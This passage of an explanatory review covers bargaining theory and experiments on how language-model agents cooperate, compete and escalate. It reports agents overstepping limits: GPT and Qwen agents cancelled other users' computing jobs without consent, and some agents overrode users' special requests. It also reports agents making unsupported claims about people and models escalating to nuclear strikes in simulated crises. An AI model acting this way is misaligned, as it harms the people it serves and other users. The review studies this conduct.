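B doesn't have to refuse every time. If it yields to 10% of such demands, A still loses 1.5 points on average. The larger the demand, the less often B can yield without making the threat profitable. If A loses 5 points by carrying out the threat, B can yield to a demand for 5 points almost half the time, but to a demand for 95 points less than 5% of the time. This policy keeps threats unprofitable and spares B some of the harm if someone makes one anyway.

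Another way to refuse is to make it impossible to comply. Schelling gives the examples of bank vaults with time locks and trucks with signs saying that the driver can't turn off the alarm. A secret ballot protects voters from coercion because they have no way to prove how they voted. It also prevents them from selling their votes, so the protection rules out some deals they might have liked to make.

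As with refusing to reward whoever commits first, all this works only if the threatener knows the target's policy before committing. DiGiovanni objects that the usual argument for refusal shows only that it is irrational to threaten a target you know will refuse. A threatener may have committed earlier, when it expected a different policy. If A thought B had a 20% chance of yielding, its commitment was reasonable given what it believed, and B now loses 50 points by refusing, instead of the 30 it would lose by yielding.

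B loses 50 points from each threat it refuses and 30 from each threat it yields to, so a policy of refusing is better for B only if it prevents more than 40% of the threats B would otherwise receive. The policy is more likely to do this if others can easily observe it than if they can only guess at it.

When threateners can't tell targets apart, refusing also protects other targets more than it protects the one who refuses. Suppose again that A can threaten 100 targets. If only 14 would yield, A expects to lose 10 points by threatening everyone, so it makes no threats. If 15 would yield, A expects to gain 25 points, so it threatens everyone and carries out 85 threats, which destroy 4,675 points in total. One target's willingness to yield can therefore expose the other 99 to threats. But a target that has been threatened loses 20 fewer points by yielding than by refusing, so each has a reason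 to leave the refusing to others.

Defenders of refusal can reply that capable agents would predict one another's policies well enough to avoid such mistakes. But a threatener could adopt a policy of ignoring whether its targets will refuse, hoping they will predict this and give in. Each side then wants to settle its policy before considering the other's, as in a commitment race.

Refusing threats also requires recognizing them, which raises the baseline problem again. If A sees its demand as compensation for a past wrong and B sees it as extortion, both will act on principle when B refuses and A punishes the refusal. No policy of refusal can deter an agent that enjoys doing harm. If A gained 1 point from carrying out the threat instead of losing 5, it would gain by making the threat even if B never yielded.

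The case for refusing threats is therefore strong when threateners dislike conflict, can observe their targets' policies before committing, and agree with their targets about what counts as a threat. When those conditions don't hold, refusal can turn a transfer of 30 points into a loss of 55. This is one reason people are interested in surrogate goals, which are meant to make a failed threat less harmful without making the target more willing to give in.

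### What executed threats could cost

Threats matter most where the parties care about very different things, because one side can then easily produce what the other most wants to avoid, such as animal suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill believe that trade between groups with different values is the most likely route to a nearly ideal future. But MacAskill writes in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that if nobody can prevent threats, the future could lose much of its value or even be worse than nothing.

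Their longer essay for Forethought illustrates this with a future in which executed threats use up 1% of all resources. Let *f* be the share of resources that go into carrying out threats, and suppose that each unit spent this way does *k* times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. Compared with a future in which all resources are spent well, the value that remains is

1 − *f* − *kf*

The *f* is the good that those resources could have done, and *kf* is the harm they do instead.

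| Harm per unit, compared with good (*k*) | Value left if threats use 1% of resources | Share of resources at which no value is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 10 | 89% | 9.1% |
| 100 | −1% | 1.0% |

The threats subtract only 2 percentage points if goods and bads weigh equally, as in classical utilitarianism, but they outweigh everything good in the future if bads weigh 100 times as much.

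*k* might be large for several reasons. Some moral views give suffering more weight than happiness. On others, good things can add only a limited amount of value, while there is no limit to how bad things can get and no amount of good can make up for the bad. Even someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally would have reason to worry if suffering turned out to take far fewer resources to produce than the happiness needed to compensate for it.

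The arithmetic is correct, but the 1% is an assumption. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't estimate how often agents would carry out threats, and they say they haven't studied the subject in depth. There is little public work on it, partly because researchers fear that spreading knowledge about threats could encourage people to make them.

The example also assumes that each executed threat does as much harm as the threatener's resources allow. This is possible, since a threatener that expects the target to yield has little reason to limit the harm it threatens. But once a threat is severe enough to make the target yield, making it worse doesn't help the threatener and may make the threat harder to believe.

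A high value of *k* should make targets more willing to give in. If B would lose 5,000 points instead of 50 when A carried out the threat, B would do better to give up 30 points even if it thought A had only a 1% chance of following through. People who consider suffering especially bad would therefore tend to give in, unless they had a policy of refusing, and threateners would have to carry out fewer threats. But Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people with the best values may also be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

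Better technology could make the problem larger or smaller. Forethought expects advanced AI to make contracts much more reliable, which would help groups with different values to trade. But if AI lets agents commit to keeping a bargain, it may also let them commit to carrying out a threat. More accurate predictions about who will yield would mean fewer failed threats, but would also help extortionists choose their victims.

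Laws might prevent some threats. Most legal systems already prohibit blackmail and threats of violence, but they allow many other harmful threats, especially threats to withhold a large benefit. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this as a sign that an objective line may be very difficult to draw, and they doubt that every group would accept a system that reliably prevented such threats. Existing law is weak evidence of how hard the line is to draw, because lawmakers have never had to deal with agents that could commit so firmly to carrying out threats or do harm on such a scale.

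Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that preventing these threats is worth a great deal of effort, even if prevention itself requires large sacrifices. How much it is worth depends on *k*, the weight given to bads relative to goods. If threats would otherwise use up 1% of resources, someone who weighs goods and bads equally should give up at most 2% of the future's value to prevent them. Someone who gives bads 100 times the weight should be willing to give up all of it.

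## What happens when today's AI agents compete or bargain?

Researchers have tested language models in many of the situations that bargaining theory describes, including shared fishing grounds, prisoner's dilemmas and crises that favor whoever attacks first. The results depend heavily on the rules, and a model that almost always cooperates under one set may almost never cooperate under another.

### Sharing a lake

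*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model fish in the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, and then the agents see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double in number, up to the 100-ton limit. The group can therefore catch 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent, indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends permanently.

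Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic. Each model played each version five times. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full 12 months in 53% of its runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, while most of the other models never did.

These failures seem to come more from poor foresight than from conflicting interests. Even a selfish agent has a reason to keep fish in the lake, and the instructions encouraged neither greed nor generosity. Models that were better at calculating a sustainable catch made the resource last longer. When Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much each could catch without shrinking the stock if everyone took the same amount, the resource lasted four months longer on average. Conversation also helped. Without it, the better models tended to overuse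 the resource by 22%.

Cooperation was easy to disrupt. In one test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer joined with instructions to care only about its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average agent's total catch fell from 66 units to 35. In some runs, the original agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

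If poor foresight was the problem, more capable models should manage a lake better, because restraint benefits them over time. But in a dilemma that agents face only once, foresight leads them to favor defection.

### Dilemmas with and without help

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in four such dilemmas. One was a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Bill and Rose's caps. In another, three players chose whether to contribute to a common fund. In a trust game, one player could invest with another, who could then keep all the proceeds. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each named a price, and each gained by naming one slightly lower than the other's.

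The researchers told each model to maximize its own points, matched the models in every combination, and collected over 50,000 decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a small Qwen model almost always defected. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated, and it earned the fewest points as a result.

Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can make cooperation pay:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
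- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but can see a new partner's record.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them, under a plan that everyone has seen.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

A contract for the cap game might require anyone who keeps a cap to pay the other player 2. If Rose gives, Bill gets 2 by giving and only 3 − 2 = 1 by keeping. If Rose keeps, Bill gets 0 + 2 = 2 by giving. If he keeps too, the two payments cancel out and he gets 1. Giving is therefore better for Bill whatever Rose does. In the experiment, each model proposed a contract or a mediator's plan, and the players voted on the proposals.

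In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which the models that earn more become more common.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
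| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support complete cooperation in equilibrium. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't determine which one the players will reach. In the experiment, these models usually reached the cooperative equilibrium when an outside party enforced it, but often missed it when it depended on their reputation among strangers.

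The models used reputations poorly. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record at all. Showing them more of each partner's history reduced cooperation further, just as fuller disclosure reduced trade in the auction experiments. They also cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

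Contracts produced the largest total payoff, but the models split it unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash, running without step-by-step reasoning, averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had simply cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. The payments that made cooperation worthwhile also gave the models something new to bargain over, and some bargained much better than others.

The results after selection are encouraging because pressure to earn more usually drives out cooperation, as it did here when no arrangement supported it. But the payments and the mediator's decisions were automatic, like the coded contracts in CT-Bench.

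### One agent for everyone, or one each

Agents at work compete over calendars, budgets and computer time without being given explicit payoffs. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) uses 77 scenarios involving such resources to compare a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Each agent on the team received its own user's requests and had to work with whatever was available, but was not told to compete.

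The table shows how well the two Claude models did when the team's agents could message each other. The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a share of the best achievable. The clinic row gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs for good.

| What the users share | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
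|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Machines for testing code before a release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In a fourth environment, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the team did.

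Messages were essential in some settings and harmful in others. Without them, the teams that shared a computing budget achieved only 7% of the possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. At the clinic, agents could also leave notes in patients' files. On the clinic episodes run both with and without direct messages, Opus 5 teams achieved 81% without them and 70% with them.

Many agents failed to act. In teams of four that shared a computing budget, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol's did something at least once. In teams of sixteen, only 10% and 25% did. At the clinic, agents often avoided moving a routine appointment to make room for an urgent one. When Sonnet 5's agents failed a patient, they often offered a place on a waiting list or self-care advice, while Opus 5's agents tended to book a later day.

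Other agents acted too forcefully. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' computing jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and zero for Opus 5. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario, perhaps because the forceful agents were at least managing the budget. In the group bookings, by contrast, all the overrides that Paliskara and colleagues counted went against the special request. Depending on the model, 65% to 77% of episodes had at least one of these overrides.

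In more than half of the group bookings by Claude teams, at least one agent also made a claim about a person that its information did not support. Opus 5 identified these claims, including those made by teams of its own copies, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against human ones. They also don't say that the overrides or the unsupported claims caused the teams' poor results.

### Different goals or poor coordination?

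A team can do worse than a coordinator because its agents want different things or organize themselves badly. Paliskara and colleagues did not test a team whose users all wanted the same outcome, which would have shown how much bad organization alone worsens results. The coordinator also saw every user's request, so it had better information as well as a single set of goals.

The details point mainly to poor coordination. An agent that does nothing fails its own user as well as everyone else. At the clinic, the urgent patients who missed out had their own agents, which didn't take the steps needed to book them. When the facts arrived piecemeal, at least one agent knew everything relevant by the end of the episode for 80% of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed.

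In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but it had the message in view at that point only 47% to 67% of the time. Agents that had seen the request honored it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for those that hadn't.

The fixes support the same conclusion, because most of them left the users' requests unchanged:

- In the code-testing scenarios, the researchers gave the agents the release manager's priorities, and a team leader announced which change to drop. Teams then achieved 97% of the possible value, more than the coordinator.
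- At the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day, to use information from any caller and to finish the booking before ending the call raised success to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5. Both figures beat the coordinator's.
- In the group bookings, software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed episodes. Simply running them again rescued 46%. Letting only one agent place the order hardly helped.
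- With the computing budget, a leader who had no jobs of its own and ranked the others' by value lifted teams of four and eight above the coordinator, but did not do so in the largest teams.

If the agents had been pushing hard for their own users' work, a list of priorities would probably not have been enough, since someone's work still had to be dropped. The computing budget is weaker evidence, because the leader there introduced a new goal, maximizing the total. Different goals clearly mattered when agents cancelled one another's jobs.

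The scores also don't show that every user was worse off. A team that splits a budget evenly may complete less valuable work than a coordinator that gives most of it to one researcher, but still leave some users better off. The low totals are strong evidence of waste, but weaker evidence of value-destroying conflict in the strict sense.

Much of this resembles what Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination, which they expect to fade as agents communicate better. These models still miscoordinated even though they could message each other, because they often acted before reading the messages. Conflict between agents with incompatible goals may be a separate danger. Paliskara and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which such agents readily escalated into a turf war.

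### Attack or wait

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games that resemble Fearon's story of the two gunslingers. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. An agent did best if it attacked while the other did nothing, second best if neither attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst if it was attacked while doing nothing. Games without an attack stopped after ten periods, but in the basic version the agents didn't know how long the game would last.

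Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time. Each figure below is the share of 20 games that ended in an attack:

| | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Sonnet | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 65% |
| Three agents | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% | 81% |
| Two agents, told there are ten periods | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two agents, with public messages | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 42.5% |

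Telling the agents when the game would end had the largest effect. In the tenth and last period, there is no future peace to protect, so each agent does best to attack. If both expect this, neither has a reason to hold back in the ninth period, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Several models wrote out this argument before attacking, and 60 of the 80 games ended in the first period.

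Adding a third agent increases the number of possible attackers, which explains part of the rise. If each model's agents had attacked independently and as often as they did in pairs, about 71% of the three-agent games would have ended in war, but 81% did. Most of the difference comes from Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic game but sometimes did when it faced two opponents.

Chupilkin attributes the effect of messages to signaling and reciprocity, but the timing of the attacks casts doubt on this. Agents could read a message only in the period after it was sent, and nearly all the attacks came in the first period. First-period wars fell from 51 in 80 games to 33 when agents could send messages, and what they told each other can't explain that drop because none of them had read a message yet. The agents may have been more peaceful because they expected to be able to talk, or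 because writing a friendly message made them more likely to act on it.

The instructions also ranked the outcomes but did not specify whether payoffs added up over time, so an agent could reasonably conclude either that one successful attack was the best possible result or that several periods of peace were worth more. The comparisons between versions are therefore more informative than the overall rate of war.

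### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender through sanctions and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack.

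Threats seldom made the other side back down. The models issued 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and opponents reduced their aggression on the next turn in 27% of cases. They did so in 25% of cases after actions at any nuclear level, including warnings. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents backed down without being threatened. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, so the 27% mostly reflects how others responded to one model.

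Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the positions held before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of choices. In 95% of the games, at least one side took an action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice a random "accident" built into the game turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into a full attack.

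Payne also concludes that credibility can speed up a conflict instead of preventing it. When Claude played itself, both sides found each other highly credible, but they reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn and the game ended by the seventh. This is a single game, and Payne's other results vary. GPT-5.2's two sides also found each other highly credible, but their game lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. Gemini's two sides did not find each other credible and reached the nuclear level on the first turn.

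There is better support for a narrower point, that being credible about restraint can invite pressure from rivals. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 said it would show restraint and then did. Its rivals learned that they could safely pressure it, and it lost all four of its games against other models. Claude kept its word when little was at stake, but at higher levels of escalation it usually went further than it had announced, and opponents did not adjust.

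GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. It won six of eight games, and in the median game its most escalatory action rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to threatening cities. Near the end of one game, it wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat" and used a nuclear weapon. The games with deadlines had different storylines, including two about national survival, so the deadline may not be the only cause. But the result agrees with Chupilkin's finding that a known end makes conflict more likely.

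### Did the scoring reward escalation?

After each turn, the side that had acted more forcefully gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' actions was larger. A side won outright when its lead reached 5 points. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces, but those losses did not count toward victory. An agent that made a concession while its rival escalated would therefore lose territory and get nothing in return.

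Another rule rewarded using nuclear weapons, because threats against cities counted in full only if one side had already carried out a nuclear strike. Payne hid the numerical ranking of the actions from the models, but they saw each turn's moves and results, so they could have worked out that the more forceful side gained ground.

The storylines also encouraged escalation. In one, allies would desert a leader who backed down. In another, whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win everything. In a third, the leader was told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction." Payne also gave one of the two leaders a taste for risk and dramatic gestures.

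The contest over territory was zero-sum, so no agreement could have improved both sides' scores. Real nuclear powers, by contrast, have a range of agreements that both prefer to war, because war would be terrible for both. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to concede, or that they were trying to protect their reputations. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, a model could lose by conceding.

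But the scoring can't account for the differences between models, since all three played by the same rules. GPT-5.2 held back in the open-ended games even though it was losing and had an incentive to escalate.

### The same subject without an opponent

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models for advice on nuclear policy in a setting with no opponent or score. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about a crisis or war, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 questions five times. In a crisis, they could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

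Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers about crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% of answers. The benchmark results support Payne's finding that models readily make nuclear threats, but not the finding that they readily carry them out. This difference may arise because Payne's scoring drove much of the escalation, but it could also arise because multiple-choice questions lack the history, rivalry and mounting losses of a long crisis.

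The models' advice often changed when a question was repeated. All five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the nation's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike increased this rate by at most 8 percentage points, and the change was not statistically significant for most models.

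Models that showed restraint in a crisis weren't necessarily more willing to make agreements. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. This may be partly because the models could only choose to cooperate or not. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some of the questions with a "none of the above" option, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In all 14, they proposed cooperating on conditions, which is what a state should do, according to bargaining theory, when it can't be sure its rival will comply.

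### From simulations to deployed agents

A model's behavior in an assigned role may reflect the role more than the model's own tendencies. Tewolde and colleagues told their models to care only about points, so defecting in a one-time dilemma was the correct way to follow instructions. But deployed agents also have instructions to serve particular people, some of whom will want them to bargain hard. Experiments like these can therefore show how a model acts when its user wants to win, but not how it would act without an assigned goal.

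The models don't seem to behave consistently from one game to the next. Claude Sonnet was the most peaceful model in Chupilkin's games, while GPT-5 attacked in 96% of them. In Payne's open-ended crises, Claude was aggressive and won every game against the other models, while GPT-5.2 held back. The two experiments used different model versions, but they also had different rules, and a buyer who chose an agent for its good behavior in one could find that it behaves much worse in the other.

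Small samples make rare events especially hard to judge. Claude Sonnet made no attacks in 20 basic games, but a model with a true attack rate of 14% per game would still have about a 5% chance of producing that record. An agent that negotiates thousands of times a day could do a great deal of damage even if it attacked far less often. Payne's conclusions about how a model treats its own copies rest on one game per model.

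Results also go out of date quickly. GPT-4o was the best model in GovSim in 2024 and the weakest in CoopEval two years later. Developers have already replaced most of the models in these studies. Findings about the effects of rules are more likely to last than findings about particular models, especially when several models respond in the same way and theory predicts that response. Both conditions hold for the benefits of enforceable contracts and the harm done by a known end point.

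The scenarios of Paliskara and colleagues most closely resemble deployment, because the agents use real kinds of tools and receive ordinary requests. They are also too expensive for most researchers to repeat for every new model, since running 74 of the scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes).

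## Can agents agree in advance to make conflict less harmful?

In the 100-point example, A and B fight if A has bound itself to accept no less than 75 and B no less than 45. One of them would have to accept less to prevent that fight, and they disagree about which one should. Another approach is to keep both demands and change what happens when they conflict.

A change that agents agree to in advance is a safe Pareto improvement if, whatever strategies they started with, it never leaves any of them worse off and sometimes leaves at least one better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer developed the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* for principals who have representatives, such as lawyers or AI systems, bargain for them and can't predict what those representatives will do.

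### Simulated conflict

Suppose A and B agree beforehand to replace any fight with a simulation:

1. Each makes the demand it would have made anyway.
2. If the demands are compatible, they divide the points accordingly.
3. If the demands clash, they simulate the fight and honor the result. A wins with probability 0.6, as in a real fight, and the winner takes all 100 points.

The table shows what each expects on average, with A's payoff first:

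| | Real fight | Simulated fight |
|---|---|---|
| Only A commits, and B gives way | 75, 25 | 75, 25 |
| Only B commits, and A gives way | 55, 45 | 55, 45 |
| Both commit, and their demands clash | 50, 20 | 60, 40 |

A prefers the first row and B the second. They don't have to settle which is fairer or how likely each is, because neither does worse in any row. If the simulation produces the same winner as the real fight would have, A saves 10 points and B saves 20, whoever wins.

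It would be harder to agree on a fixed division that improves on their usual result. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight*, summarizing a talk by the researcher Nathaniel Sauerberg, notes that the parties may disagree about what the usual result is, or hide what they believe. For example, A could insist that B always gives way, and that any share below 75 would therefore be a loss for A.

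An accurate simulation can help even parties who disagree about the odds. When A put its chance of winning at 80% and B put A's chance at 45%, no split could satisfy both, and a lottery with fixed odds fails for the same reason. But A expects 80 points from an accurate simulation and 70 from a real fight, while B expects 55 and 35, so both prefer the simulation. But they would have to supply honest data about their forces, which could expose their weak points.

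DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a historical precedent, but warns that the comparison is imperfect. As with Powell's lottery, this works only if the losing side cannot start a real fight afterwards.

The parties must also keep bargaining as they did before, which is hard because simulating the fight makes refusal more attractive. If only A has committed to 75, B used to do better by taking 25 than by fighting for an expected 20. A simulated fight is worth 40 to B, so B now does better to refuse, and A gets 60 on average instead of 75. A therefore has no reason to accept the simulation unless B will still give way whenever it would have done so before.

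### Representatives with different goals

Oesterheld and Conitzer keep the bargaining the same by changing what the representatives want. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament appoints a commission as its representative to decide whether to claim the desert. Either way, each commission would raise an army, because a country without one could be invaded. If both countries claim the desert, they fight a devastating war.

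The parliaments could instead tell their commissions to raise no army, to send only the country's leader to make any claim, and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war. Each commission then faces a choice with the same structure as before, so it should claim or yield as it would have done with an army, but no one gets hurt if both claim the desert.

Each instruction takes effect only if the other parliament issues a matching one. Without this condition, one country could send an army against a rival that had none. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that conditional instructions like these can support any safe Pareto improvement in equilibrium, as long as each party's usual result is at least as good as what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

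They assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is reasonable for a representative that truly has the new goals, but one that knows a clash is harmless might take more risks.

Requiring an improvement to be safe also rules out some good deals. Suppose a dispute gives one party 4 and the other 0, with each equally likely to get the 4, and a compromise would give each 3. The compromise is better on average, since each party can otherwise expect only 2. But it isn't safe, because the party that would have received 4 gets only 3.

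### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an added goal that draws threats towards something the principal does not care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the name in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

Suppose again that A demands 30 points from B and threatens to inflict a loss of 50, at a cost to itself of 5. B refuses 80% of such demands. A surrogate goal would work as follows:

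1. B chooses an act that would also cost A 5 points but would do B no harm, such as A burning its own money.
2. B gives its AI agent the goal of preventing that act, and makes the agent care about it as much as about a loss of 50 points.
3. B shows A that the agent has this goal.
4. A demands 30 points and threatens to burn 5 of its own.
5. B's agent refuses 80% of the time, as before. A then burns the money, and B loses nothing.

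| | A threatens B's interests | A threatens the surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| A's expected gain | 2 | 2 |
| B's expected loss | 46 | 6 |
| Expected destruction | 44 | 4 |

The demand and the odds stay the same, so A has no reason to object. A surrogate goal makes failed threats harmless to the target, but it doesn't prevent extortion, since B still hands over 30 points a fifth of the time.

If the two threats work equally well, A could still choose the harmful one. DiGiovanni suggests having A lose slightly fewer points with the harmless threat. For example, B's agent could respond to a threat to burn 4.9 of A's own points as it would to a harmful threat that would lose A 5 points.

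This margin is hard to get right because, as Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out, the two sides rarely know exactly how attractive each threat is. If B makes its surrogate goal only slightly more attractive to threaten, A may still prefer to threaten B's real interests, but if B makes it much more attractive, B's agent will give up more.

*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) measures that loss with the Nash bargaining solution. If A is certain to carry out its threat, B pays half the difference between the threatened harm and what A would lose by carrying it out. If B would lose 50 points and A would lose 5, B pays (50 − 5)/2 = 22.5 points. If B's agent instead treats the burning of money as a loss of 60, B pays 27.5.

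### Why an agent might refuse

If every party adopts the same safe Pareto improvement, they all gain by definition. But DiGiovanni lists several reasons a party might not want to adopt one.

Other parties might bargain harder because a clash would now harm them less. A can guard against this by agreeing to the simulation only if B keeps its original demands. But that condition doesn't protect A if B rejects the simulation and demands more because it thinks A is likely to give in.

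The parties may also insist on different improvements. Suppose A will replace the fight only with a lottery that gives it a 75% chance of the prize, while B will accept only one that gives A a 55% chance. Both parties prefer either lottery to fighting, but if neither gives way, they fight anyway. As Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest, a party can accept whichever improvement the other proposes and still gain, but a party known to do this will usually get the smaller share.

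An improvement on the usual way of bargaining may also be worse than some third option. B might agree that a surrogate goal is better than its current policy but still prefer to refuse all threats, if it thinks threateners will notice and not threaten it.

### A guarantee against the worst outcomes

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, looked for an improvement that each agent would choose for itself. Their agents submit programs that can read one another's code, as in Tennenholtz's games, but the agents may predict one another incorrectly.

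In their example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting for their principals, A and B. Slot 1 is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, slot 2 is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant may hold out for its principal's favorite slot because it expects the other to give way.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage, which they call renegotiation:

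1. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their original plans.
2. If the result would be wasteful, each announces a set of outcomes that it would accept instead, all at least as good for both sides.
3. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, they follow their original plans.

A can offer, as a fallback if the two clash, to accept any outcome that gives B exactly 1 and A at least 1. B would get 1 by giving way to A, so it gains nothing by provoking a clash. If the fallback were worth 2 to B, B would have a reason to hold out. B can make the same offer with the roles reversed, and the two sets of acceptable outcomes overlap at slot 3. The assistants don't have to agree on which slot is fair or on a single improvement to propose.

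Under the paper's assumptions, adding such an offer never lowers an agent's own estimate of its expected payoff. If every agent adds one, each gets at least as much as it would in the efficient outcome it likes least.

This guarantee helps an agent only if a fight would leave it worse off than the efficient outcome it likes least. When two agents divide 100 points, that outcome is surrendering everything and getting 0. The guarantee therefore adds nothing in the usual example, where A expects 50 points from a fight and B expects 20. But if fighting took 150 points from each of them, they would expect −90 and −110, and the guarantee would raise both to at least 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that agents with certain beliefs would not agree to anything better.

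The result rests on several assumptions:

- **Beliefs:** no agent expects others to treat it worse because it is willing to renegotiate.
- **Timing:** the agents choose their programs independently, so none can influence another by committing first.
- **Verification:** each program can read the others and tell how they would have responded to a different program.
- **Information:** everyone knows everyone's payoffs.
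- **Ties:** an agent makes an offer if it expects to do equally well with or without it.

In an April 2026 research agenda, DiGiovanni reconsiders some of these assumptions. The main argument for the first is that A can withdraw its fallback if B bargains harder, which would remove B's reason to do so. But B may not look closely at A's program. If B knows only that A uses safe Pareto improvements, it might bargain harder against every agent that uses them.

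The agenda also acknowledges a flaw in the 2024 program. The program makes its offer unconditionally, so B has little to lose by being more aggressive. DiGiovanni expects that a conditional offer would fix this but had not confirmed it. Unpublished work also suggests that the agents may not have to commit independently. Until someone has checked both claims, the theorem is best read as evidence that self-interested agents could avoid the worst conflicts, not as a finished method.

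### Moral hazard

Agents may demand more when conflict is less harmful, just as people may take more risks when they have insurance. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose talks fail 10% of the time and each failure destroys 30 points, for an average loss of 3. Cutting the damage to 10 points lowers the average loss to 1, but if both sides then demand so much that talks fail 40% of the time, the average loss rises to 4. Even if failures become harmless, a party that raises its demand may take more from the other.

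B should therefore take part only if doing so won't raise A's demand. DiGiovanni's agenda describes two ways to make this precise:

- **Participation independence:** A makes the same demand as it would have made if B had not taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** A makes the same demand as it would have made if it had known beforehand that B would not take part.

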